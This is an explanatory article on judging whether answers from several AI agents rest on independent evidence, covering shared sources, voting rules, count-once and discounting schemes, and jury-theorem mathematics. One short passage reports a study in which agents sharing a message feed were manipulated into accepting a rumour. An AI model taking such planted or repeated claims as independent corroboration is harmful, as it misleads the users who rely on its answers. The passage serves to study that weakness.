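# Independence of evidence sources when aggregating answers from multiple AI agents

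## When two answers rest on independent evidence

When a system combines answers from several AI agents, their evidence is independent to the extent that the answers can go wrong separately. An agent is an AI model, together with its instructions and tools, that produces an answer to a question. Developers put the same question to several agents because they expect agreement to indicate that an answer is true. That expectation is sound when the agents worked from different evidence, but further matching answers may add almost no support if the agents all used the same evidence or their models learned the same error in training.

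Suppose a user asks four agents for a country's population density. One finds 150 people per square kilometre in the national statistical office's table. Another looks up the population (6 million) and the area (40,000 square kilometres), divides, and also gets 150. The other two cite news stories whose authors took the figure from the office's table.

Each agent returns a report, meaning its answer together with the reasons or citations it gives. An aggregation rule then turns several reports into one answer, one probability or an abstention, which means giving no answer or passing the question on. Four reports support the figure of 150, but all four may derive from one table. That table would then be their evidence root, the original observation, dataset or document from which a report derives.

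### Voting across agents and across samples

Majority voting, the simplest aggregation rule, returns the answer given by the most agents, even if they are fewer than half. It ignores where the agents' answers came from. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) assembled a pool of thirteen agents that ran on only five base models, the trained language models underneath the agents. Six agents put the question to a model directly, three gave the model a persona, two added retrieved documents, and two took a vote among five answers from a single model. Llama 3.2 was the base model for six of the thirteen agents, so a majority vote includes six votes from the same model.

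Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, which means voting among several answers from one model, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning, sampled many responses with some randomness, and kept the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Their explanation was that a hard problem often has several lines of reasoning that lead to its one correct answer, while faulty lines are less likely to reach the same wrong answer.

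When a model's most common answer is wrong, voting lowers accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) states that more samples then only reinforce the wrong vote. For example, a model might give a particular wrong answer half the time, the right answer 30 percent of the time, and scattered others the rest of the time. A vote among 64 samples would then be right only about 3 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a single sample.

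The value of agreement therefore depends on how often wrong answers match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on Qwen3, an open model that can run with or without a written reasoning phase using the same weights. Althoubi collected eight answers to each problem and computed the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If five of the eight are wrong and four of those five match, the chance is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 0.6. Turning the reasoning phase on raised this chance in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on the MATH-500 problems. There was no measurable net loss for voting, because the reasoning phase also made the model wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half its answers were correct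 shrank by a factor of 2.7.

### What independence means

Two reports are independent evidence if their errors are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. In symbols, for agents A and B:

P(A and B both wrong | truth) = P(A wrong | truth) × P(B wrong | truth)

The condition "once the true answer is fixed" matters because two competent agents will usually agree even if their evidence is independent, since both tend to be right. They are dependent if B errs more often on the questions A gets wrong than on other questions of the same kind.

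Suppose agents A and B are each right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, both are right 64 percent of the time and both are wrong 4 percent of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94 percent of the time (64 cases out of 68). If B copies A, they always agree, and their shared answer is right 80 percent of the time, the same as A's alone. The gap widens with more possible answers. If wrong answers are spread evenly over ten values, independent agents give the same wrong answer only 0.4 percent of the time, so when they agree, they are right more than 99 percent of the time.

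The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the errors of two reports go together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always wrong together). Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Statisticians can convert ρ into an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

Independence is different from disagreement. Two agents can read the same table and disagree because one misplaced a decimal point, but an error in the table would still affect both answers. Two agents that consult separate, accurate surveys will rarely disagree, and their agreement is strong evidence that the answer is correct.

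Different wording is no better as a sign of independence, because an agent can restate an article in fresh sentences or build a new argument on the same weak point. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) warns that different explanations may rest on one connection that nobody has verified. In its experiments with a shared feed of messages, a rumour was still accepted in more than half of the outcomes, both under majority voting and when a judge model with access to the original material reviewed the case.

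*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI models to write and test software, calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence because vendors train on overlapping public text, build on common base models, and check their products against common test suites. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a checker from another model family did not share fewer errors with the judge it was meant to correct, contrary to what the experiment's designers expected. A Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba had the most similar errors of any two different models in the experiment. Model names are more informative when they show that two agents run on the same base model, since correlated errors are then to be expected.

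### How agents come to share errors

The plainest cause is a shared document. If the statistical office mistyped a figure, every agent that reads its table will repeat the mistake.

Copies of one document have the same effect and are harder to spot, because each copy has its own address, headline and date. A press release that forty outlets reprint is still one evidence root. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which search agents all answer with the correct year, 1945. One cites two sources with separate roots and another cites three sources that share a single root, but a score based only on the final answer would rate them equally. The paper also reports that, of 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had all passed a correctness check, 33.2 percent cited several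 web addresses that led back to one root. This figure covers only one service, and the rate may differ for others.

Agents can also share a search index. Even if their queries differ, they search the same pages, and none of them can retrieve a page that the index lacks. Berti-Equille lists a shared retrieval corpus as a cause of correlated errors, along with a shared base model and a shared prompt template.

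Training data is a less visible common source. A shared prior is a belief that several agents hold because their models learned it from similar text, whatever sources they cite. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) looked for the effects of shared priors in rough estimates of quantities that models could not look up. Different models erred on the same items and in the same direction. Similar training text could explain this, but so could peculiarities of the questions or mistakes in the answer key. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the items as possible key errors, and removing them barely changed the result, so the key is not the main cause. The other two explanations remain open. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared errors on questions of Colombian law, where models that answered wrongly mostly chose the same wrong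 option.

Answers can also lose independence when one agent reads another's answer. The second agent's report may look like a separate opinion when it partly repeats the first, and after a few rounds of summarising, a reader may see the agreement but not the original source. A shared prior makes this worse. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured how twelve models respond when an outside source proposes an answer, and found that a model accepts a proposal more readily if it already considered that answer likely. For example, if a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, the model most likely to accept the error is one already inclined towards 137. An agent is therefore a poor check on another agent that makes similar mistakes.

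Finally, agents can misread the question in the same way. A well-known question from early 2026 is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to models from three companies (Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini), and all of them recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the bare question wrong in all twenty trials, so self-consistency would have returned the wrong answer unanimously. When Jo's instructions made the model state the goal of the task before concluding, it was right 85 percent of the time.

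Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 questions of this type, each with an impossible premise obscured by distracting numbers. The best of twelve models avoided the trap in 54.8 percent of the questions, and eight models stayed below 30 percent. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers selected questions that a strong model had already answered incorrectly. They also found that models could often supply the missing common sense when asked about it directly, so the models shared a tendency to be distracted, not necessarily a gap in knowledge.

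Provenance, the record of which sources, tools and other agents' outputs went into a report, can reveal some of these causes, such as a shared document, a shared index or an answer taken from another agent. It would not have helped in the car-wash case, where the agents made the same mistake without sharing a source.

### When a calculation is a second source

In the opening example, the agent that divided population by area looks like the best candidate for independent support, because no other agent did that calculation. Whether it provides any depends on where it got the two numbers. Suppose it took them from the same statistical office table that lists the density figure. The table below shows which faults would then affect which reports.

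| Fault | Agent that reads the density | Agent that divides, using the same table | Agents that cite news stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The census missed 10 percent of residents | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The office misprinted the density as 510 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| The agent slips in its division | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The user meant land area, and the table includes lakes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

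The calculation catches a misprint in the density column but not an undercount in the census, because the undercount carries through the division. An evidential route is the whole path to an answer, made up of the evidence root and the method applied to it. The calculating agent changed the method but kept the root, so its answer gives independent support with respect to some faults and no support with respect to others.

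To avoid the census error, the agent would need a population figure from a separate source, such as a register of residents. An international database would help only if its compilers had not copied the number from the same office. Even a separate population count would not correct the misreading about lakes, because that error comes from the question, not the data.

### Older rules against double counting

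Journalists faced these problems long before AI. They look for two or more independent sources, and in some situations *The New York Times* has required at least two for a fact that it does not attribute to a single speaker. Two people who each saw a traffic accident can count as independent sources. They don't if one only heard about it from the other, or if both saw it but agreed on a common story before anyone interviewed them.

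Intelligence services call this failure circular reporting. One piece of information reaches an analyst through several channels and looks like several confirmations. The standard example is a set of forged documents from the early 2000s that appeared to show that Saddam Hussein's Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The documents came from SISMI, Italy's military intelligence agency. Other countries' agencies then cited them as evidence when they told their own governments that the purchase had happened. A US intelligence official later told the *Los Angeles Times* that colleagues had not realised it was "the same bad information coming in different doors".

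Medicine has the most exact rule, which makes the study the unit of evidence, however many publications describe it. The rule appears in *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter in the methods handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. One clinical trial may yield a main paper, a conference abstract and several later analyses, which reviewers must link and treat as one study. They must still keep the extra publications, since a later paper may contain details of the trial's design that the main paper left out.

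Linking papers that report the same trial can take what the handbook calls "detective work". The papers may share no authors, fail to cite each other, and even give conflicting figures, so reviewers compare registration numbers, sponsors, locations, dates and the number of participants.

An AI model can recognize that two papers come from the same study and still count them as independent evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the main paper from STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, along with a later analysis of STRIVE and a paper from a separate trial, ARISE. When asked which of the two added papers came from an independent study, the model chose ARISE in all ten calls. In five separate calls that asked it to weigh the evidence for the drug, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration every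 time.

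## Aggregation rules that take account of where answers come from

Majority voting gives each report one vote, so a document's influence grows with each agent that reads it. Under several other rules, the system checks where a report came from before counting it. These rules differ in how much a developer must know about the reports and in what the system does when that information is missing.

Suppose a user asks which of two ports, A or B, handled more cargo last year. Four agents answer A, each relying on a different news site's copy of the same press release. A fifth answers B, using the transport ministry's record. The sixth also answers B, after adding up ship arrivals in a tracking company's log that the ministry did not help compile. Assume each of the six answers, taken alone, is equally likely to be right. Majority voting returns A by four votes to two.

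*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that a rule given only two matching reports cannot assign the right level of confidence both when the second is a copy of the first and when it is an independent observation. Each agent must therefore report where its answer came from, or the developer must assume something about how the reports are related.

### Requiring two separate routes

Under a route requirement, the system returns an answer only if a set number of independent evidential routes, usually two, support it. The system traces each report back to its evidence roots and groups the reports by answer. It then looks in each group for two reports that have no root in common. If exactly one answer has such a pair, the system returns that answer. If none does, it abstains.

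He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give an exact test for this, which they wrote for agents that keep a memory between conversations. They draw provenance as a graph, with an arrow from each item to everything derived from it. A root is an item with no arrow leading into it. If R(u) is the set of recognised roots behind report u, then reports u and v count as independent when

R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅

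To count as independent, two reports must each have at least one recognised root and have none in common. The first condition matters for answers that come from a model's memory, which have no recorded root. Without it, they would count as independent of every other report because they share no root with any of them.

In the ports example, the four reports for A all have the press release as their root, so no two of them pass. The reports for B have different roots, the ministry's record and the ship log, so the system returns B.

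The test treats a small overlap like a complete one. Suppose the ship log lacked figures for March and the sixth agent filled the gap from the ministry's record. The sixth agent's report would then have two roots, one shared with the fifth agent's report. B would fail the test, and the system would abstain, even though eleven months of the calculation rest on separate data.

He and Yu also specify what the system returns in place of an answer. "Unknown" means the available records do not support the claim, and the system must not present this as evidence that the claim is false. "Unavailable" means someone has erased, sealed or lost an item the claim depends on. If two incompatible claims both meet the requirement, the system marks them as conflicted and must either disclose the disagreement or abstain. When someone withdraws a root, the system rechecks every claim that depends on it and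 keeps only those that still have enough support.

Researchers tested a program on 24 cases they had written by hand. It blocked all 19 statements that should have been blocked and let through all five that had proper support, whereas a simpler rule that only checked source labels let through 18 of the 19. The program did not trace a full provenance graph, because the cases already listed the roots. The test therefore shows that the logic works when the roots are known, but not how often they would be known in a working system.

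*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adapts a stricter test from the study of hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of the Prophet Muhammad. Hadith scholars recorded the chain of people who had passed on each report and graded each person in it. In Raja's version, a "narrator" is anything that originates or handles a claim, including a source, a program that extracts text, or a particular version of a model. Two chains corroborate each other only if they share no narrator. B would fail this test if the fifth and sixth agents ran on the same model version, even though their roots are separate.

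A chain takes the grade of its weakest narrator. Corroboration can raise a claim's grade up to a fixed limit, but only if at least one of its chains already meets a minimum grade, so weak chains alone cannot raise it. The system also separately checks the claim against what it already holds. If the claim is consistent but its chain is weak, the system holds it until another chain arrives. If the claim contradicts existing knowledge, the system quarantines it when the chain is weak and sends it to a human reviewer when the chain is strong. Raja tried this on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and could not get the system to vouch for more than 4.8 percent of them, mainly because the content check could not judge most of the text.

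Another weakness of a fixed minimum of two routes is that it ignores how many sources were consulted. A calculation by Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, illustrates the problem. Suppose each source supports a claim 90 percent of the time if the claim is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false, and that 20 percent of such claims are true. If two of three sources support the claim, the probability that it is true is about 0.39. If two of six do, it is about 0.001, because four of the sources consulted did not support the claim. Both cases would satisfy a two-route requirement. The more sources a system consults, the more likely a false answer is to have two that support it. A developer can guard against this by also counting the roots that were consulted and did not support the answer. Pages that no agent retrieved should not be counted, since their absence is not evidence against the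 answer.

### Assigning routes in advance or checking them afterwards

He and Yu's test and Raja's both apply after the agents have answered. A developer can instead assign each agent a different type of route beforehand. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system for medical questions that obtains one answer from the model's memory, one from a curated local collection and one from a live search of outside sources. A verifier then compares the answers and declares a consensus if at least two of the three agree and the evidence contains no serious unresolved contradiction.

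If there is no consensus, the verifier can choose a single pathway's answer if it has better evidence than the others. Otherwise it reports that the question needs more searching. This rule is looser than a strict two-route requirement, which would never accept an answer from only one pathway.

Answers obtained in different ways can still depend on the same source. For example, a clinical guideline in the local collection may also have been in the model's training data. If so, the answer from memory and the answer from the collection agree because of one document. The same applies to a calculation that takes its inputs from the official record, as in the population density example.

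Assigning routes saves work when it succeeds. In the example, three agents, one each sent to the news, the official record and the ship log, would have found the same three roots as the six agents did. If agents search freely, most may end up on whatever page ranks highest, and a developer who checks for this later will find out only after paying for the answers.

Checking afterwards covers routes that nobody planned, but it depends on complete and honest provenance. Bara points out that a participant who gains from appearing independent may hide a source or invent one. Even accurate records cannot rule out a common cause that nobody recorded. For instance, two datasets with different names may sample the same population, and two sensors may pick up the same interference. Disjoint roots therefore make independence more plausible but do not prove it. The two approaches work well together because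 a developer can assign the routes and then check where each one led.

### One vote per evidence root

A count-once rule gives each root one vote, however many reports derive from it. The system groups the reports by root, reduces each group to a single answer, and takes a majority vote among the groups. In the ports example, the press release supports A, and the record and the ship log support B, so B wins by two votes to one.

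*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) compares two ways of reducing the reports from each root to one answer. The first-child rule keeps the earliest report and ignores the others. Root majority uses the answer that wins a vote among the reports.

The choice matters when agents read the same document differently. Suppose the first agent to read the press release misread it and answered B, while the other three correctly answered A. The first-child rule would record three roots for B and none for A, so B would appear to have unanimous support. Root majority would still give the press release's vote to A. If a root's reports split evenly, root majority must either break the tie or leave that root without a vote.

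Shao and colleagues calculated how much accuracy each version loses. In their model, a yes-or-no question has two sources, each source produces three reports, and each report is right 65 percent of the time. They varied the error correlation ρ between reports from the same source. The model specifies how reports arise, so they could calculate the correct probability for every possible set of reports and compare it with the probability each rule gives. The table shows the average squared difference, where 0 is a perfect match.

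| Error correlation within a source (ρ) | Count every report | First-child rule | Root majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

A value of 0.0447 corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points in the stated probability. Both count-once rules are exact when reports from one source always err together. They lose information when the reports' errors are partly independent, because a second report then adds some evidence. At ρ = 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.7 independent reports, but a count-once rule counts them as one.

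Root majority comes closer than the first-child rule at every level of correlation below 1. The difference comes from sources whose reports split two to one. In this model, such a split is worth exactly one report for the majority side, and root majority gives it that weight. The earliest report agrees with the majority only two times in three, so the first-child rule gives the majority side a net third of a vote on average.

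Count-once rules also produce an answer more easily than a route requirement does. If only the four press-release agents had replied, a count-once rule would return A on a single vote, while a two-route requirement would abstain. When reports have no known root, treating each as its own root may count copies several times, and putting them all into one group may discard independent evidence.

A developer can apply the rule in code or write it into the instructions of a model that combines the reports. Code is safer if a model can recognise a shared source and still count it twice, as GPT-5.5 did with the two STRIVE papers. Shao and colleagues also found that the effect of such instructions varied from one model to another.

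Some methods group reports by content instead of by origin. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes one that merges redundant reasoning from different agents and then examines the points where their arguments diverge. This can stop several agents from winning a vote by repeating one faulty argument. But grouping by content is a poor substitute for tracing reports to their roots, because Bara found that a method that grouped reports by text similarity responded far more to wording than to common origin.

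### Discounting reports that share a root

Between counting every report and counting each root once, a developer can give each additional report from the same root a partial vote. Wu proposes a rule of this kind. It works on the log-odds scale, on which a probability p becomes log(p/(1 − p)) and independent pieces of evidence simply add up. The procedure is as follows:

1. Convert each report into a number that shows how strongly it supports the claim. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For an agent that is right 70 percent of the time on a two-answer question, it is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.
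2. Sort the reports into blocks with a common origin. Wu puts reports together if their sources have the same author or descend from the same document, or if one agent saw a summary of another's source.
3. Add up the numbers within each block and multiply the sum by 1/[1 + ρ(m − 1)], where m is the number of reports in the block and ρ is the error correlation within it.
4. Add the blocks together, along with the log-odds that the claim was true before any report came in, and convert the total back into a probability.
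5. Return the claim if the probability is above an upper threshold, reject it if it is below a lower one, and abstain in between.

When all reports are equally reliable, as in the ports example, the discount amounts to counting fractions of votes. The four press-release reports form one block, with a combined weight of 4/(1 + 3ρ). The two reports for B are each in their own block, so their combined weight remains 2.

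| ρ within the press-release block | Votes for A | Votes for B | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | A |
| 0.3 | 2.11 | 2 | A |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 2 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | B |

The answer changes at ρ = 1/3. At ρ = 0 the rule is ordinary voting, and at ρ = 1 it gives the same result as counting each root once.

The thresholds in the last step can prevent the system from relying on a narrow lead. If each report is right 70 percent of the time and the two answers start out equally likely, the probability of A is 52 percent at ρ = 0.3, and the probability of B is 67 percent at ρ = 0.8. A system that answers only above 75 percent would abstain in both cases, although plain majority voting would have put A at 84 percent.

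The right value of ρ depends on where the mistakes come from. If the press release is short and clear, nearly every wrong answer will come from an error in the release, and ρ will be close to 1. If it is long and confusing, agents will also make separate reading errors, which lowers ρ. Wu suggests estimating ρ from questions with known answers, but has neither done this nor tested the rule for sorting reports into blocks. Wu measured a system that uses a simpler vote with hand-set weights, so the results don't show how well the discount works.

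The formula is also an approximation. Wu claims it is exact only at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1. Bara shows that it is also exact for values in between if the reports are numerical estimates whose errors are normally distributed, with equal variance and the same correlation between every pair.

For yes-or-no answers, however, Shao and colleagues found that the formula gives three agreeing reports slightly too much weight in their model, 1.88 votes instead of 1.70 at ρ = 0.3. This excess weight changes the result in the ports example. If each report is right 65 percent of the time, the four press-release reports are worth about 1.75 votes in the same model at ρ = 0.3, but the discount counts them as 2.11. B is then the better answer, and the switch from A to B comes at a ρ of about 0.22. When the vote on a two-answer question is close, the discount therefore tends to favour the larger block.

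### Voting by model family

A developer can account for shared priors by grouping reports by model family, meaning models that the same company built with a similar design and similar data. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested this by having 17 models from eight families answer questions about images. All the models saw the same image for each question, so the experiment isolates the effect of the models themselves.

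Models from the same family made more similar errors than models from different families. On the VQAv2 benchmark, the average error correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Bugaud estimated that the 17 models were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent ones, depending on the benchmark. Five of the 17 belonged to a single family, Qwen2.5-VL, and when those five made the same mistake, they could outvote better models.

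Bugaud's main rule, hierarchical family voting, has two rounds. In the first, the models in each family vote among themselves, with each vote weighted by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's accuracy. A model that is right 80 percent of the time has a weight of 1.39, and one that is right 60 percent of the time has 0.41. In the second round, each family casts one vote for its winning answer, weighted in the same way by the accuracy of the family's combined answers. The rule has no option to abstain.

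The comparison in the table is with a weighted vote that ignores families. Figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Rule | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote without families | 86.70 | 85.87 | 64.02 |
| Hierarchical family voting | 86.57 | 85.27 | 64.18 |
| Partial correction for family size and quality | 86.87 | 86.07 | 64.33 |
| Trained scorer | 87.38 | 86.48 | 66.47 |

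Giving each family one vote lowered accuracy on two of the three benchmarks. It did help on the questions it was meant for, where the best single model was right but the majority was wrong. Family voting got 18 to 26 percent of these right, while the ordinary weighted vote got none, as expected from how Bugaud selected them. Such questions were rare, making up 2.5 percent of VQAv2, so the gain there came to about 0.65 percentage points overall. Family voting also lost 1.5 points on the easier questions that made up almost half of that benchmark, which slightly outweighed the gain.

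Those losses came from weak families. On TextVQA, which requires a model to read text in images, one family's only model was right 46 percent of the time, while the Qwen2.5-VL models were among the best. Giving each family one vote shifted influence from the strong models to the weak one. In Bugaud's analysis, family voting helps only if errors are more similar within families than between them, every family is right more than half the time, and the families differ in size.

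The partial correction avoids most of this problem. It divides each model's weight by the size of its family raised to the power 0.4, so five related models together have the influence of about 2.6 unrelated ones. It also gives more weight to families whose best member is accurate. It improved on the ordinary weighted vote by only 0.17 to 0.31 percentage points, but it did so on all three benchmarks.

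The trained scorer did best. It is a classifier that learns which candidate answer to trust from questions with known answers. Its inputs include how many models and how many families support each candidate. Its most informative input on VQAv2 and GQA was the leading answer's margin under the partial correction, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from information about families. All of these rules also need each model's accuracy, and Bugaud took the weights for family voting from the same questions on which he measured the results. A developer without labelled questions could not reproduce those results.

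Family voting would not reliably solve the ports example, because it ignores the documents. If the six agents ran on models from six equally accurate families, A would still win by four votes to two. B would win if the four press-release agents happened to share a family and the other two came from two other families. A system whose agents share both documents and models would need to group their reports by document and by model family.

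### When nobody knows how far reports overlap

A developer may suspect that reports share evidence but have no record of which ones do. Engineers have long had this problem with sensor networks, where one station's estimate can pass through several others and return looking like new information. Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann published in 1997, combines two numerical estimates without assuming anything about how their errors are related.

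Each estimate comes with a covariance matrix P, which describes how uncertain it is. If the errors were independent, the inverses of the two matrices could simply be added, because the inverse measures how much information an estimate contains. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the inverses instead:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the user normally chooses it to make the combined uncertainty as small as possible. The combined estimate uses the same weights, ω and 1 − ω. Because they add up to 1, combining an estimate with a copy of itself changes neither the estimate nor its uncertainty.

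For example, suppose two agents each estimate the cargo at both ports. The first agent's estimates have a variance of 1 for port A and 4 for port B, and the second agent's have the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 for each port, or 3.2 in total, compared with 5 for either agent alone. If the agents' errors were independent, the correct variance for each port would be 0.8, so the rule would overstate it by a factor of two. With only one quantity and two equally precise estimates, the rule would not reduce the variance at all.

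The cautious rule applies a similar principle to belief functions, which can express a report's evidence as partial support for an answer, with the rest left uncommitted. When several reports support the same answer, the rule keeps only the strongest support. It then weighs the support for different answers against each other.

In the ports example, all six reports are equally strong, so the cautious rule produces a tie. The four copies of the press release count as one report for A, but the official record and the ship log also count as only one report for B. The rule cannot add weight to B for having independent sources, so the system must abstain or break the tie another way.

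Partial knowledge of how sources depend on each other can help recover some of that lost evidence. Shao and colleagues mention a version of covariance intersection that splits an error into a part known to be independent and a part whose correlation is unknown, and a version of the cautious rule for partly overlapping evidence. A developer who knows the roots in the ports example could apply the cautious rule within each root and treat separate roots as independent. The press release would then count once for A, and the record and the ship log would each count in full for B, the same two-to-one result as counting each root once.

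## What probability theory shows about shared evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785, gives a mathematical justification for majority voting. It applies to a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The group has an odd number of members, so it cannot tie. The theorem assumes that each member is right with the same probability, that this probability is above one half, and that the members' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, adding members makes a correct majority more likely, and its probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

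Majority voting can improve accuracy substantially even when the voters are mediocre. If each voter is independently right 60 percent of the time, a group of three reaches the right answer 65 percent of the time, a group of 11 about 75 percent and a group of 101 about 98 percent. As the group grows, the share of correct votes tends toward 60 percent, so a correct majority becomes more likely.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against inferring it from voters' lack of influence on one another. A secret ballot prevents influence, but the voters may still have heard the same misleading witness or learned the same faulty method. If one voter errs, that is a sign that something they share was misleading, so the others are more likely to have erred too. The same applies to agents that run separately but share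 a document or training data.

### The effective number of votes

The cost of correlated errors follows from a short calculation. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let v be the variance of one score and ρ the error correlation between any two votes. The variance of the sum of n scores has n terms equal to v, one for each vote, and n(n − 1) terms equal to ρv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

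(v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of n* independent votes would have a variance of v/n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n* = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Eight votes at ρ = 0.3 are therefore worth about 2.6 independent votes (8/3.1). As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Votes cast | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
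| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.4 |

At ρ = 0.3, going from eight votes to 32 adds the equivalent of about half an independent vote. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or district tend to give similar answers. Wu's discount for reports that share an origin is the same formula divided by the number of reports.

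For agents that are repeated samples from one model, ρ has a simple interpretation. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, assume that the model has a fixed chance of answering each question correctly and that the samples are independent once the question is fixed. The correlation across questions is then

ρ = (variance of the model's accuracy from question to question) / [p(1 − p)]

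where p is its average accuracy. A model that is right 80 percent of the time on every question has a ρ of 0. One that always gets the same 80 percent of questions right and always gets the others wrong has a ρ of 1, and voting cannot change its answers. In both cases the agents never communicate.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also give a limit for voting on two-answer questions. However many samples vote, the accuracy of the vote can differ from the average accuracy of a single sample by at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). At p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.9, the limit is 3.2 percentage points.

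The effective number describes how much the share of correct votes varies, but it does not determine how often the majority is right. For example, two models can both be right 80 percent of the time on average. Model 1 is certain to be right on half the questions and has a 60 percent chance of being right on the rest. Model 2 has a 90 percent chance on four fifths of the questions and a 40 percent chance on the remaining fifth. Both have a ρ of 0.25, so any number of votes from either model is equivalent to at most four independent votes.

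| Samples that vote | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 84% | 86% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |

Model 1 is more likely right than wrong on every question, so its majority answer becomes more accurate as votes are added. Model 2 has a 60 percent chance of error on each question in the hardest fifth. A few votes help by removing occasional errors on the other questions, but with more votes the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on the hardest fifth.

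Model 2 illustrates what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Votes become independent if one holds fixed everything the voters have in common, including the question and the evidence. But there will almost always be some combinations of these shared factors under which most voters are wrong. The jury theorem requires both independence and better-than-even accuracy, which realistic groups rarely have together.

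The encyclopedia replaces the second assumption with a weaker one. Voters may do badly on some questions, provided that an accuracy of 40 percent is no more common than an accuracy of 60 percent, and the same holds for every other pair of accuracies equally far below and above 50 percent. Adding votes then cannot reduce overall accuracy, because a larger group gains as much on a 60 percent question as it loses on a 40 percent one. However, accuracy is no longer guaranteed to approach 100 percent as votes are added. Model 2 fails even this weaker condition because it has 40 percent questions but no 60 percent ones to offset them.

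### Jurors who hear the same evidence

In the jury theorem, each vote is a separate signal about the truth. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, replaced this with an assumption closer to a courtroom. The truth (X) influences the evidence (E), and the jurors vote (V) on the evidence alone:

X → E → V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ

The votes are now independent given the evidence, but they are still correlated given the truth. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". The observer will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. If the votes were independent given the truth, the first ten would not help predict the eleventh.

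Dietrich and List define a juror's competence relative to an ideal reading of the evidence, which is the verdict the best possible interpreter would reach without knowing the truth. They assume each juror is more likely than not to match that reading. But even the ideal reading can be wrong, for instance if the wind has carried an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. This is because the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to agree with the ideal reading of the evidence, as the proof in an earlier version of the paper shows (Dietrich and List, 2002). Extra jurors therefore correct errors of interpretation but not errors in the evidence.

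Suppose, for example, that the evidence points the right way 90 percent of the time and each juror matches the ideal reading 80 percent of the time. A single juror is then right 74 percent of the time. Three jurors reach 82 percent and eleven reach 89 percent, but no jury can exceed 90 percent.

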